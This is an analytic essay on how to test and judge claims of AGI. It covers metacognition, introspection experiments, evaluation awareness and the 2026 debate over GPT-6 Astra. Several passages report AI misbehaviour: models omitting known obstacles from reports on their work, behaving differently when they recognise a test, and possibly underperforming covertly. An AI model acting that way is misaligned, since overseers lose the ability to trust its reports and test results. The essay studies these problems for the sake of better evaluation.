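A model may do well on any of these tests by judging how hard the question is rather than what it knows itself. Almost anyone can tell that a question about a minor medieval bishop is hard. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) suggest checking whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model can predict it. The only earlier study to try this used models about as capable as GPT-3, and they describe its results as mixed but generally positive.

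### Acting on confidence

A system's stated confidence is only useful if the system acts on it. Animals can't give a percentage, so researchers watch what they do. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and later tested whether they could pick it out from others. Before some tests, the monkeys could decline and take a smaller but certain reward. They were more accurate when they chose to take the test than when they had no choice, so they were declining tests they would probably have failed.

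The same design works for AI. Suppose a system gains one point for a correct answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets nothing for passing. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile on average when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k > 0, which means p > k ÷ (1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses one point, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three points, and to 90% if it loses nine. Evaluators can change the penalty from round to round without changing the questions. As the penalty rises, a system that monitors itself well will decline to answer more often, mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

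Christopher Ackerman used a similar method in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), letting models either answer a question themselves or hand it to a teammate. Models released since early 2024 showed some ability to use their own confidence, but this ability was weak and depended on the situation.

A system could pass this kind of test without thinking about its own thinking. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that animals may just be avoiding situations that feel uncertain. This objection is serious for a theory of the animal mind but matters much less for judging AGI, because a system that reliably avoids answering when it would be wrong has the ability that the definition requires.

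The system also has to tell its user about the problems it notices. Otherwise it is like an employee who notices that a file is missing and doesn't mention it, who is not much more useful than one who never noticed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, a report published with the models, as finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

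### Predicting one's own behavior

Introspection is harder to test than metacognition, because a model can make a true statement about itself for the wrong reason. "I am a language model" is true, but the model may be repeating its training. Binder and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing two models. If a model has some access to itself that others lack, it should predict its own behavior better than another model that has studied it. Their method had five steps:

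1. Give a model a short task, such as completing "Near the summits of Mount". Suppose it writes "Fuji".
2. In a separate conversation, ask what the second character of its response to that task would be. The correct answer is "u". The model has to answer immediately, because otherwise it could write out "Fuji" and read off the letter.
3. Train the model on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behavior.
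4. Train a different model on the same number of questions about the first model's behavior.
5. Compare the two models' predictions on sets of tasks that were not in the training.

| Model whose behavior they predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 3.1 70B) |

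Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't just mean that one of them was better at the task. More training didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. They then asked the model to predict its behavior on tasks where that behavior had changed. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

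The models could also partly predict how variable their answers would be. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". Training Llama on its own behavior reduced its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, after equivalent training to predict Llama, had an average error of 21.3 points.

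These abilities were narrow. The models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when challenged, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5%. The training also didn't consistently improve the models' performance on most of the Situational Awareness Dataset.

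Binder and colleagues suspect that the models were simulating themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model may internally work out the answer, "Fuji", and then find the letter. This would explain why the models failed on long stories. Self-simulation would also be a fairly limited kind of introspection, because the model would be repeating the same process without observing how it works.

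### A stricter comparison

GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, so each may be bad at imitating the other for reasons unrelated to self-awareness. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by comparing models with close relatives. The study tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training.

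The researchers used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's internal preference is easy to measure because the model gives each sentence a probability. They compared this preference with the model's answer when they asked which sentence was better English. If a model could introspect, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

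Models predicted each other better when their probabilities were more alike, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The two ways of measuring a single model's preferences agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This contradicts Binder and colleagues less than it seems to, because Song and colleagues gave their models no special training, and Binder's models could hardly predict themselves before training either. GPT-4o's initial accuracy was 32.6%, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. Models may therefore have little introspection of this kind by default but be able to learn a narrow form of it. Confirming this would require repeating Binder's experiment with nearly identical models.

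### Noticing an inserted concept

A more direct test changes a model's internal state and asks whether it notices. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published the first version in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection:

- The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
- The description depends on that state, so it would change if the state did.
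- The model doesn't get the description by reading its own earlier words.
- The model has registered the state as a state of its own, and isn't just blurting out a word.

The experiment relies on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. This left a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the dust pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

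Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Asking "What are you thinking about?" would have been too easy a test, because the pattern added for "dust" makes the model more likely to say that word, so it might give the right answer without detecting the injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength of injection. It had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its true rate of false alarms was probably below 3%. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions either.

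Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything before adding, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make the model talk only about the injected concept. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Gallup's red dye test. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the bread pattern to the activations that came before the word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on how odd the conversation looked.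 This experiment is more relevant to ordinary use, where a system may need to know whether it meant to do something.

### The experiment in other models

Several teams repeated the injection experiment in 2026 with models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated which parts of the network were responsible, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the share of trials in which a model reported an injection, whether or not it named the concept.

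| Model | Detected a real injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma before assistant training (*Mechanisms*) | About 40% | 42% |
| Gemma after assistant training (*Mechanisms*) | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma with its tendency to refuse removed (*Mechanisms*) | 64% | 7% |

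The results for Gemma show why a detection rate can't be interpreted without a false-alarm rate. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Training made "no" its default answer, and features in the layers soon after the injection could override it when they detected a disturbance.

The same training seems to have hidden some of the ability. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and detection rose sharply when the researchers removed the tendency to refuse. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that information about the injection appeared in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and faded before the model answered. A judge who reads only a model's answers may therefore underestimate what the model can detect.

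Lederman and Mahowald found that models were much worse at naming the injected concept than at noticing that something had happened. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had detected the concept imprecisely, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, such as "sand" for "dust". The model probably gave correct names because the injection made it more likely to say the word. Consistent with this, it named the right concept far less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer.

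Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one setting where Qwen did well, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so a willingness to say yes to strange questions explains only part of the effect.

### Introspection or a general alarm

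In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when the models could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

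The result gives good reason to doubt that these models can recognize an injection as such, but it is weaker evidence that they don't introspect at all. A person who feels jittery may not know whether the cause is coffee or illness, but they have still noticed something about themselves. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not know where a disturbance came from, but they argue that much simpler machinery would produce the same answers. For example, nobody would call a program self-aware because it printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large.

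Outside researchers couldn't test Claude because they have no access to its activations. Lindsey found that Claude could copy a sentence correctly while naming an unrelated concept injected into its activations, so it kept the sentence and the concept apart to some degree. But Lindsey didn't ask Claude to tell an injection from a misleading prompt, so these results don't show whether it can.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. In one, the labels came from a model's activations as it read descriptions of ethical and unethical acts, so the model could have predicted them just by judging the acts. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that the text gave no clue, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the most common label.

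People would not score perfectly on tests like these. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the right but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Since generally intelligent people can be wrong about why they did something, a definition of AGI shouldn't require accurate introspection.

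Metacognition may not require introspection. A system could learn from its track record that it often gets dates wrong, and then check every date, without observing its internal states. The injection experiments are better evidence about how language models work than about whether they are AGIs.

### Conscious experience

Some people will still want to know whether a system is conscious, for instance because it might be able to suffer. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking at how a system is built. They drew up a list of 14 indicators by working out what several scientific theories of consciousness would each require of a machine.

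Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when one part of the mind makes it available to all the others. Its indicators include specialized modules and a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts to them. Higher-order theories hold that a conscious state is one that the mind represents itself as having. One of their indicators is a monitor that separates reliable perceptions from noise, so good evidence of introspection would count slightly towards consciousness.

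Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. Their approach assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny. The theories behind the indicators also disagree, so a system could have most of the indicators from one theory and none from another. The list can make someone more or less confident that a system is conscious, but there is no score at which a system counts as conscious.

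Asking a language model whether it is self-aware is much easier than testing it, but models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their inner lives. Lindsey writes that this gives them "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. A model could probably write movingly about loneliness in either case, so such writing is little evidence of self-awareness. A denial is no more informative, because developers often train models to deny having feelings.

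The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed keeping a machine from learning anything about consciousness during its development, then seeing whether it produced ideas such as a mind leaving its body. But consciousness comes up in novels, diaries and ordinary conversation, so removing every trace of it from the training data would leave little for a language model to learn from.

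### Knowing that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that someone is testing it. It is one of the skills in the Situational Awareness Dataset. It is unremarkable in people, who know when they are sitting an exam, but in an AI system it makes the results of other tests harder to trust.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model already recognized many tests, sometimes without writing that it had, and thinks it is safe to assume that later versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That assumption is sensible when designing a test, but as a prediction it goes beyond what OpenAI found.

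The problem was already serious for GPT-6 Astra. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo Research, a company that tested the model, said that because of this awareness, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

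Suppose that when a system doesn't know an answer, it says so 90% of the time if it recognizes that it is being tested and 50% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, but the rate in ordinary use will be 50%.

How much evaluation awareness affects a claim of AGI depends on what the test measures. A system that proves a hard theorem has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew that someone was watching, so evaluation awareness does little to weaken a pass on a test of ability. It can cast doubt on a failure, because a system that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly. Transformer reports that OpenAI wrote it would probably be unable to catch GPT-6 Astra doing this covertly. That statement describes the limits of OpenAI's checks and is not evidence that the model did it.

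Passing a test of habits is less informative if the system recognizes the test. Habits such as asking about unclear requests, admitting ignorance and reporting missing files are useful only if the system keeps to them in ordinary work. A judge who relies on such tests should check how often the system showed signs of recognizing them, and compare its results with a sample of real work that users have agreed to share. If the system admits ignorance much less often in real work than in the test, the judge should use the figure from real work.

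## Turning the results into a verdict

A judge who tests a system for all four markers will probably get mixed results. The system might prove a new theorem but forget it by the next day, or do well on an honesty test only because it recognized the test. The judge needs a rule for combining the results, and different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same system.

### Rules for combining tests

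The strictest rule requires a system to pass every test. Suppose there is one test for each of the four markers, and a true AGI has a 90% chance of passing each, regardless of how it does on the others. Its chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the rule wrongly rejects it 34% of the time. The rule is much better at keeping out lesser systems, since one with a 30% chance on each test would pass all four only 0.8% of the time.

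One remedy is to allow a second attempt at any failed test, with new questions. If the two attempts are independent, the rule rejects only 4% of AGIs, though it accepts 7% of lesser systems.

The judge could instead require a set number of passes. Requiring three out of four would accept 95% of AGIs and 8% of lesser systems. A longer list works better. Requiring eight passes out of ten tests of the same kind would accept 93% of AGIs and 0.2% of lesser systems. But this rule ignores which tests the system failed. A system could pass eight tests and still lack lasting memory, which would rule it out of most jobs.

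Averaging can hide the same gap, and it is harder to justify across markers than within one test because the results have no common unit. Adding a distance between nouns to a Brier score makes no sense. The judge could convert every result to a percentile of human performance, but would still have to decide how much weight to give creativity relative to metacognition.

The remaining approach is to treat each result as evidence and use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the system is an AGI. The table uses the same four tests and starts from a probability of 20%.

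| Tests passed | Chance for an AGI | Chance for a lesser system | Probability of AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 0.8% | 95% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 7.6% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 41.2% | 0.2% |

After three passes and one failure, the judge is almost exactly undecided, and a rule with only two verdicts has no way to record that. The judge can also add new tests later. But the answer depends on pass rates that people have to estimate.

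It is probably best to require only the few abilities that an AGI can't do without, such as storing new memories and noticing when an answer is a guess, and to count everything else as evidence. The judge would allow a second attempt at each required ability.

### When four passes are worth one

These figures assume that the tests are independent. If their results are perfectly correlated, a lesser system that passes one test passes all four, which happens 30% of the time instead of 0.8%. Four passes then raise the probability of AGI from 20% to only 43%, the same as one pass would.

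Even a little dependence between the tests makes passing all four much weaker evidence. Suppose that one lesser system in ten has trained on material resembling all four tests and always passes, while the rest pass each test 22% of the time. The average pass rate is still 30%, but about 10% of lesser systems pass all four tests, so four passes raise the judge's estimate to 62% instead of 95%.

Language models' scores tend to rise and fall together, as the studies of general factors found. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, gives a reason why some of them should. Software can check a mathematical proof, and developers can generate endless practice problems whose answers they know are right. Much the same is true of programming, but not of military strategy. Record scores in mathematics, coding and formal proof may therefore have a common cause, and a judge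 should count them as closer to one pass than three.

Marcus says that inferring excellence at everything from excellence at mathematics is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

### Ten tasks and a bet

The best-known rule that counts passes comes from a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They say four tasks suit ordinary adults, two require experts and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans".

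| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check |

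A system that passed all six tasks in the first two rows would still need two from the last row. Almost no human could pass eight, so passing would be very strong evidence of AGI, but failing is weak evidence against it. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence.

The rules are better than the pass mark. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task using modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges acceptable to both sides decides the result, and it can give credit for a task that is clearly feasible but that nobody has bothered to attempt.

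If Marcus loses, he donates $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he donates $20,000. As a pure gamble, this makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than 91% confident of winning. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance.

The count was still low in 2026. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus as saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. In September, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Marcus credited that model with one or two tasks, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). This is Marcus's opinion as a party to the bet, not a ruling by the judges.

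The task of formalizing proofs looks closer to being solved than it did in August, when Marcus quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis as saying that it did not seem close. Since then, AI systems have produced enormous computer-checked proofs, but mostly of their own results. The bet's clarified version requires converting 20 out of 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics.

### Questions with fixed criteria

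The same forecasting site has two older questions, both from 2020, about when a general AI system will arrive. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| Question | Conversation | Knowledge or reasoning | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot competition | 90% on Winograd schemas; a 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
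| General AI | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average | Assemble a model car from instructions; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first try |

Fixed criteria stop anyone from changing the standard after seeing the results, but they can become outdated. For example, the SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. In 2020 this was a sensible guard against memorization, but training data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly contains more, so a language model trained on it would fail the condition if it were applied strictly, however good the model is at mathematics.

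Someone also has to run the tests, but a developer whose model can do research mathematics has little reason to spend weeks on an Atari game from the 1980s. The Marcus–Brundage rule about feasible but untried tasks avoids this problem but gives the judges more discretion.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its largest investors, limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, and OpenAI's board would decide when that was. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if those had not already expired in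 2030.

The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Billions of dollars depended on the panel's decision, but the announcement included no definition of AGI or test for the panel to apply. The experts would have had to resolve the wider disagreement about what counts as AGI themselves.

The two companies never had to decide whether the September claims amounted to AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that a fixed term had replaced the AGI trigger in their contract. A fixed term is a much better clause because both companies can agree on when it ends. The change also meant that when OpenAI's president suggested AGI had arrived, the contract didn't require an outsider to check.

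### The claims of September 2026

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March. His claim at least came with a definition, though a strange one. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, explains that Huang was answering a podcast host who defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the host hadn't said the company must last, and he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

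The September 6 claim, made three days after Astra's launch, came with none. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reshared it and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Nobody can refute his claim by testing one model, because it may be about a different one.

Brockman was more careful when reporters asked questions. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", left people to judge Astra for themselves, and said he personally thought it qualified. OpenAI's launch page did not call Astra an AGI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Many headlines therefore sounded firmer than OpenAI's own position.

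### Which tests Astra had taken

On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was an AGI. The comparison separates direct results from estimates, results of earlier models and abilities with no comparable test, so that a missing test doesn't look like a failure. The table adds some other tests already discussed.

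| Test | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra by September 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, 62.7% without | Passed with the adapter |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | Passed, far above ordinary people |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | No agreed pass mark |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional software tasks) | 59.3% | No agreed pass mark |
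| Marcus–Brundage tasks | One or two of ten, according to Marcus | Failed so far |
| Turing test | Earlier GPT models only | Not run |
| Lovelace test | Earlier GPT models only | Not run |
| Robot student test | None; a degree takes years and Astra was a week old | Not run |
| Profile of ten mental faculties | None; good tests are missing for four of them | Not run |

Other models' results can't fill the gaps. For example, Astra would probably do well in a Turing test, given that GPT-4.5 did, but nobody had tested it.

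Pooling results from different systems also makes it very easy to claim AGI falsely. Suppose five systems each have a 30% chance of passing each of four independent tests. The chance that at least one system passes a given test is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that the group covers all four tests is 48%, compared with 0.8% for a single system. A company with a dozen models could therefore present an impressive list of passes even if none of its models could pass more than two or three of the tests.

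Critics shouldn't pool failures from different systems either. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. But Astra had been out for only a week, so an earlier system must have made most of those decisions.

### The case that AGI had already arrived

The most careful argument for AGI came before Astra existed, in an essay published in Nature in February 2026 by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They reject the idea of a decisive test and prefer a "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence, which they say is how we judge intelligence in other people.

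As Johnson explains, the lowest tier of this evidence is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier above it includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary science, which very few humans achieve. They argue that current models already meet the lower two tiers and that this is enough.

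They also have a good reply to the complaint that models make things up. People have false memories and biases too, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

The cascade measures the level of a model's abilities better than their range. A model can reach the expert tier and still be unable to do something that any ten-year-old can do, so a judge also needs to check the lowest tiers.

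The philosopher Edward Feser raises a different objection, quoted in Briggs's *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. He says that the essay never seriously defines intelligence, so it can't establish how to detect it, and that its evidence amounts to "a stale appeal to the Turing test". In his view, such a test shows what would make people judge a machine intelligent, which is different from what would make it intelligent.

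That distinction is sound, but the comparison with the Turing test doesn't fit the expert tier. A machine can't fake a correct proof the way it can fake being human in a chat, because a convincing simulation of a correct proof is itself a correct proof. Feser's objection is strongest if AGI requires real understanding behind the behavior, and much weaker if AGI is defined by what a system can do.

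### The case against

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the essay confuses high scores with flexibility in the real world. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, including photographs they had not seen before, though nobody thinks the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

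Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best evidence comes from a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while models gave confident verdicts. They take this as a reason to look beyond behavior. But unjustified confidence is a behavior that a calibration test would catch, so the study is a better argument for testing metacognition than for giving up on tests.

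They also accuse AGI's supporters of weakening the term's original meaning, for example by defining AGI in terms of economically useful work. This is only partly right. The researchers who popularised the term stressed flexible learning, but Gubrud's earlier paper was about machines that could take over industrial and military work.

Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Businesses can take years to adopt a new technology, so we can infer little from a modest forecast about what the technology can do.

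Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since Astra forgot what it had learned as soon as a session ended. But he was doubting that Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and most definitions of AGI require less. Anyone who searches long enough will also find something that an eight-year-old can do and a particular professor can't. A failure matters more if many everyday tasks depend on the missing ability, as many do on memory.

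Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but not to think it false, since without a definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

### Facts or words

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) tries to explain why people with the same evidence reach different verdicts. It takes the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human psychology or efficient learning. Economic definitions gave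 no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might reach different scores. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The paper notes that the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of a set of private ARC puzzles, but scores on such puzzles have since risen enormously, which changes this factual part of the dispute.

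A judge can often separate the two kinds of dispute by asking both sides to predict the result of the same test. Walsh expected Astra to fail something easy for a child, which anyone can check. Marcus and Brundage disagree about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, so their dispute is mostly factual too. But Feser and the Nature essayists could agree on every test score a model will ever get and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so no further benchmark will settle their dispute.

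The paper also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. These questions are awkward for Huang because, as Marcus told NPR's *Jensen Huang is out* (2026), Nvidia invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, that then use the money to buy its chips. Marcus also has an interest, because he has staked some money and much of his reputation on the opposing view. Such interests are a reason to prefer criteria that somebody neutral can check, though they don't make either man wrong.

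Forrester did better than most in this respect, because it published its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before it declared Astra an AGI. But the criteria are easy to meet. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals "across domains", yet the first of its four stages requires competence only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, so a system could apparently reach that stage of AGI without being general.

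The verdict on Astra in September 2026 therefore depends on the definition.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible competence like an individual person's (the Nature essay) | Yes | Its authors thought that earlier models already qualified |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes, narrowly | Astra wrote its own tools and learned within a session |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown | Nobody had compared it with workers across most jobs |
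| Versatility of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly no | It did not retain what it learned |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Its success was in one kind of game |

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which Astra did not do. This seems too strict, since that harness doesn't give the system memory that human players have.

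If AGI has its usual meaning, a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, the fairest verdict is "not shown". Astra was far better than ordinary people at mathematics and at least as good at learning unfamiliar games. Its results on long or dependable work were much less impressive. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

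The most useful missing test would give Astra and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar job for several weeks. It would show whether Astra can retain what it learns, work out what its colleagues want and recognize its own mistakes. It would also compare Astra with workers, as OpenAI's definition requires. The test would have to use Astra itself, because a later model's success would not show that Huang was right in September.

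## Why the threshold could be crossed without notice

If nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, the first AGI may be a later model, or possibly an earlier one that was underrated. Either way, people might not realize it at the time. The novelist Robin Sloan thinks this has already happened, and in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) dates AGI to 2020 and compares its arrival to "crossing into another state without noticing the sign".

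### One grain at a time

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap, starts with two claims. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Anyone who accepts both must still call it a heap when only one grain is left. A similar argument about AGI could start with a pocket calculator, which isn't an AGI. If a tiny improvement never turns a system that isn't an AGI into one, then no series of tiny improvements ever will, however capable the system becomes.

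Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in this argument, and their accounts have different implications for when AGI arrives. Suppose four successive models score 60, 75, 85 and 95 on a scale of general ability, and every reasonable definition of AGI puts the cutoff between 70 and 90.

Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. A word's boundary depends on how everyone uses it, in a way too complicated to trace. On this view, one of the last three models was the first AGI, but research could not reveal which.

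Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine (1975), count a statement as true if it holds for every reasonable cutoff. With a cutoff of 70, the second model is the first AGI; with 80 it is the third, and with 90 the fourth. So it is true that there was a first AGI, even though no particular model can truly be called the first. A historian could say only that AGI arrived no earlier than the second model and no later than the fourth.

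Degree theorists allow statements to be partly true. "This is an AGI" might be 25% true of the second model and 75% true of the third. There would then be no date on which AGI arrived, just as there is no date on which a child becomes tall.

Contextualists, such as Diana Raffman and Delia Graff Fara, think the boundary of a vague term moves depending on what people are comparing. When someone compares two very similar things, they put both on the same side of the boundary. This account best explains how AGI could arrive unnoticed, because reviewers usually compare a new model with the one before it. If each difference is small, they never find the boundary between the two models.

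None of these accounts gives a judge a date to announce, but a judge can still choose a cutoff, just as most countries set the age of adulthood at 18 although nobody matures overnight. Models also don't always improve gradually. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, and a jump that large in every ability at once would be hard to miss.

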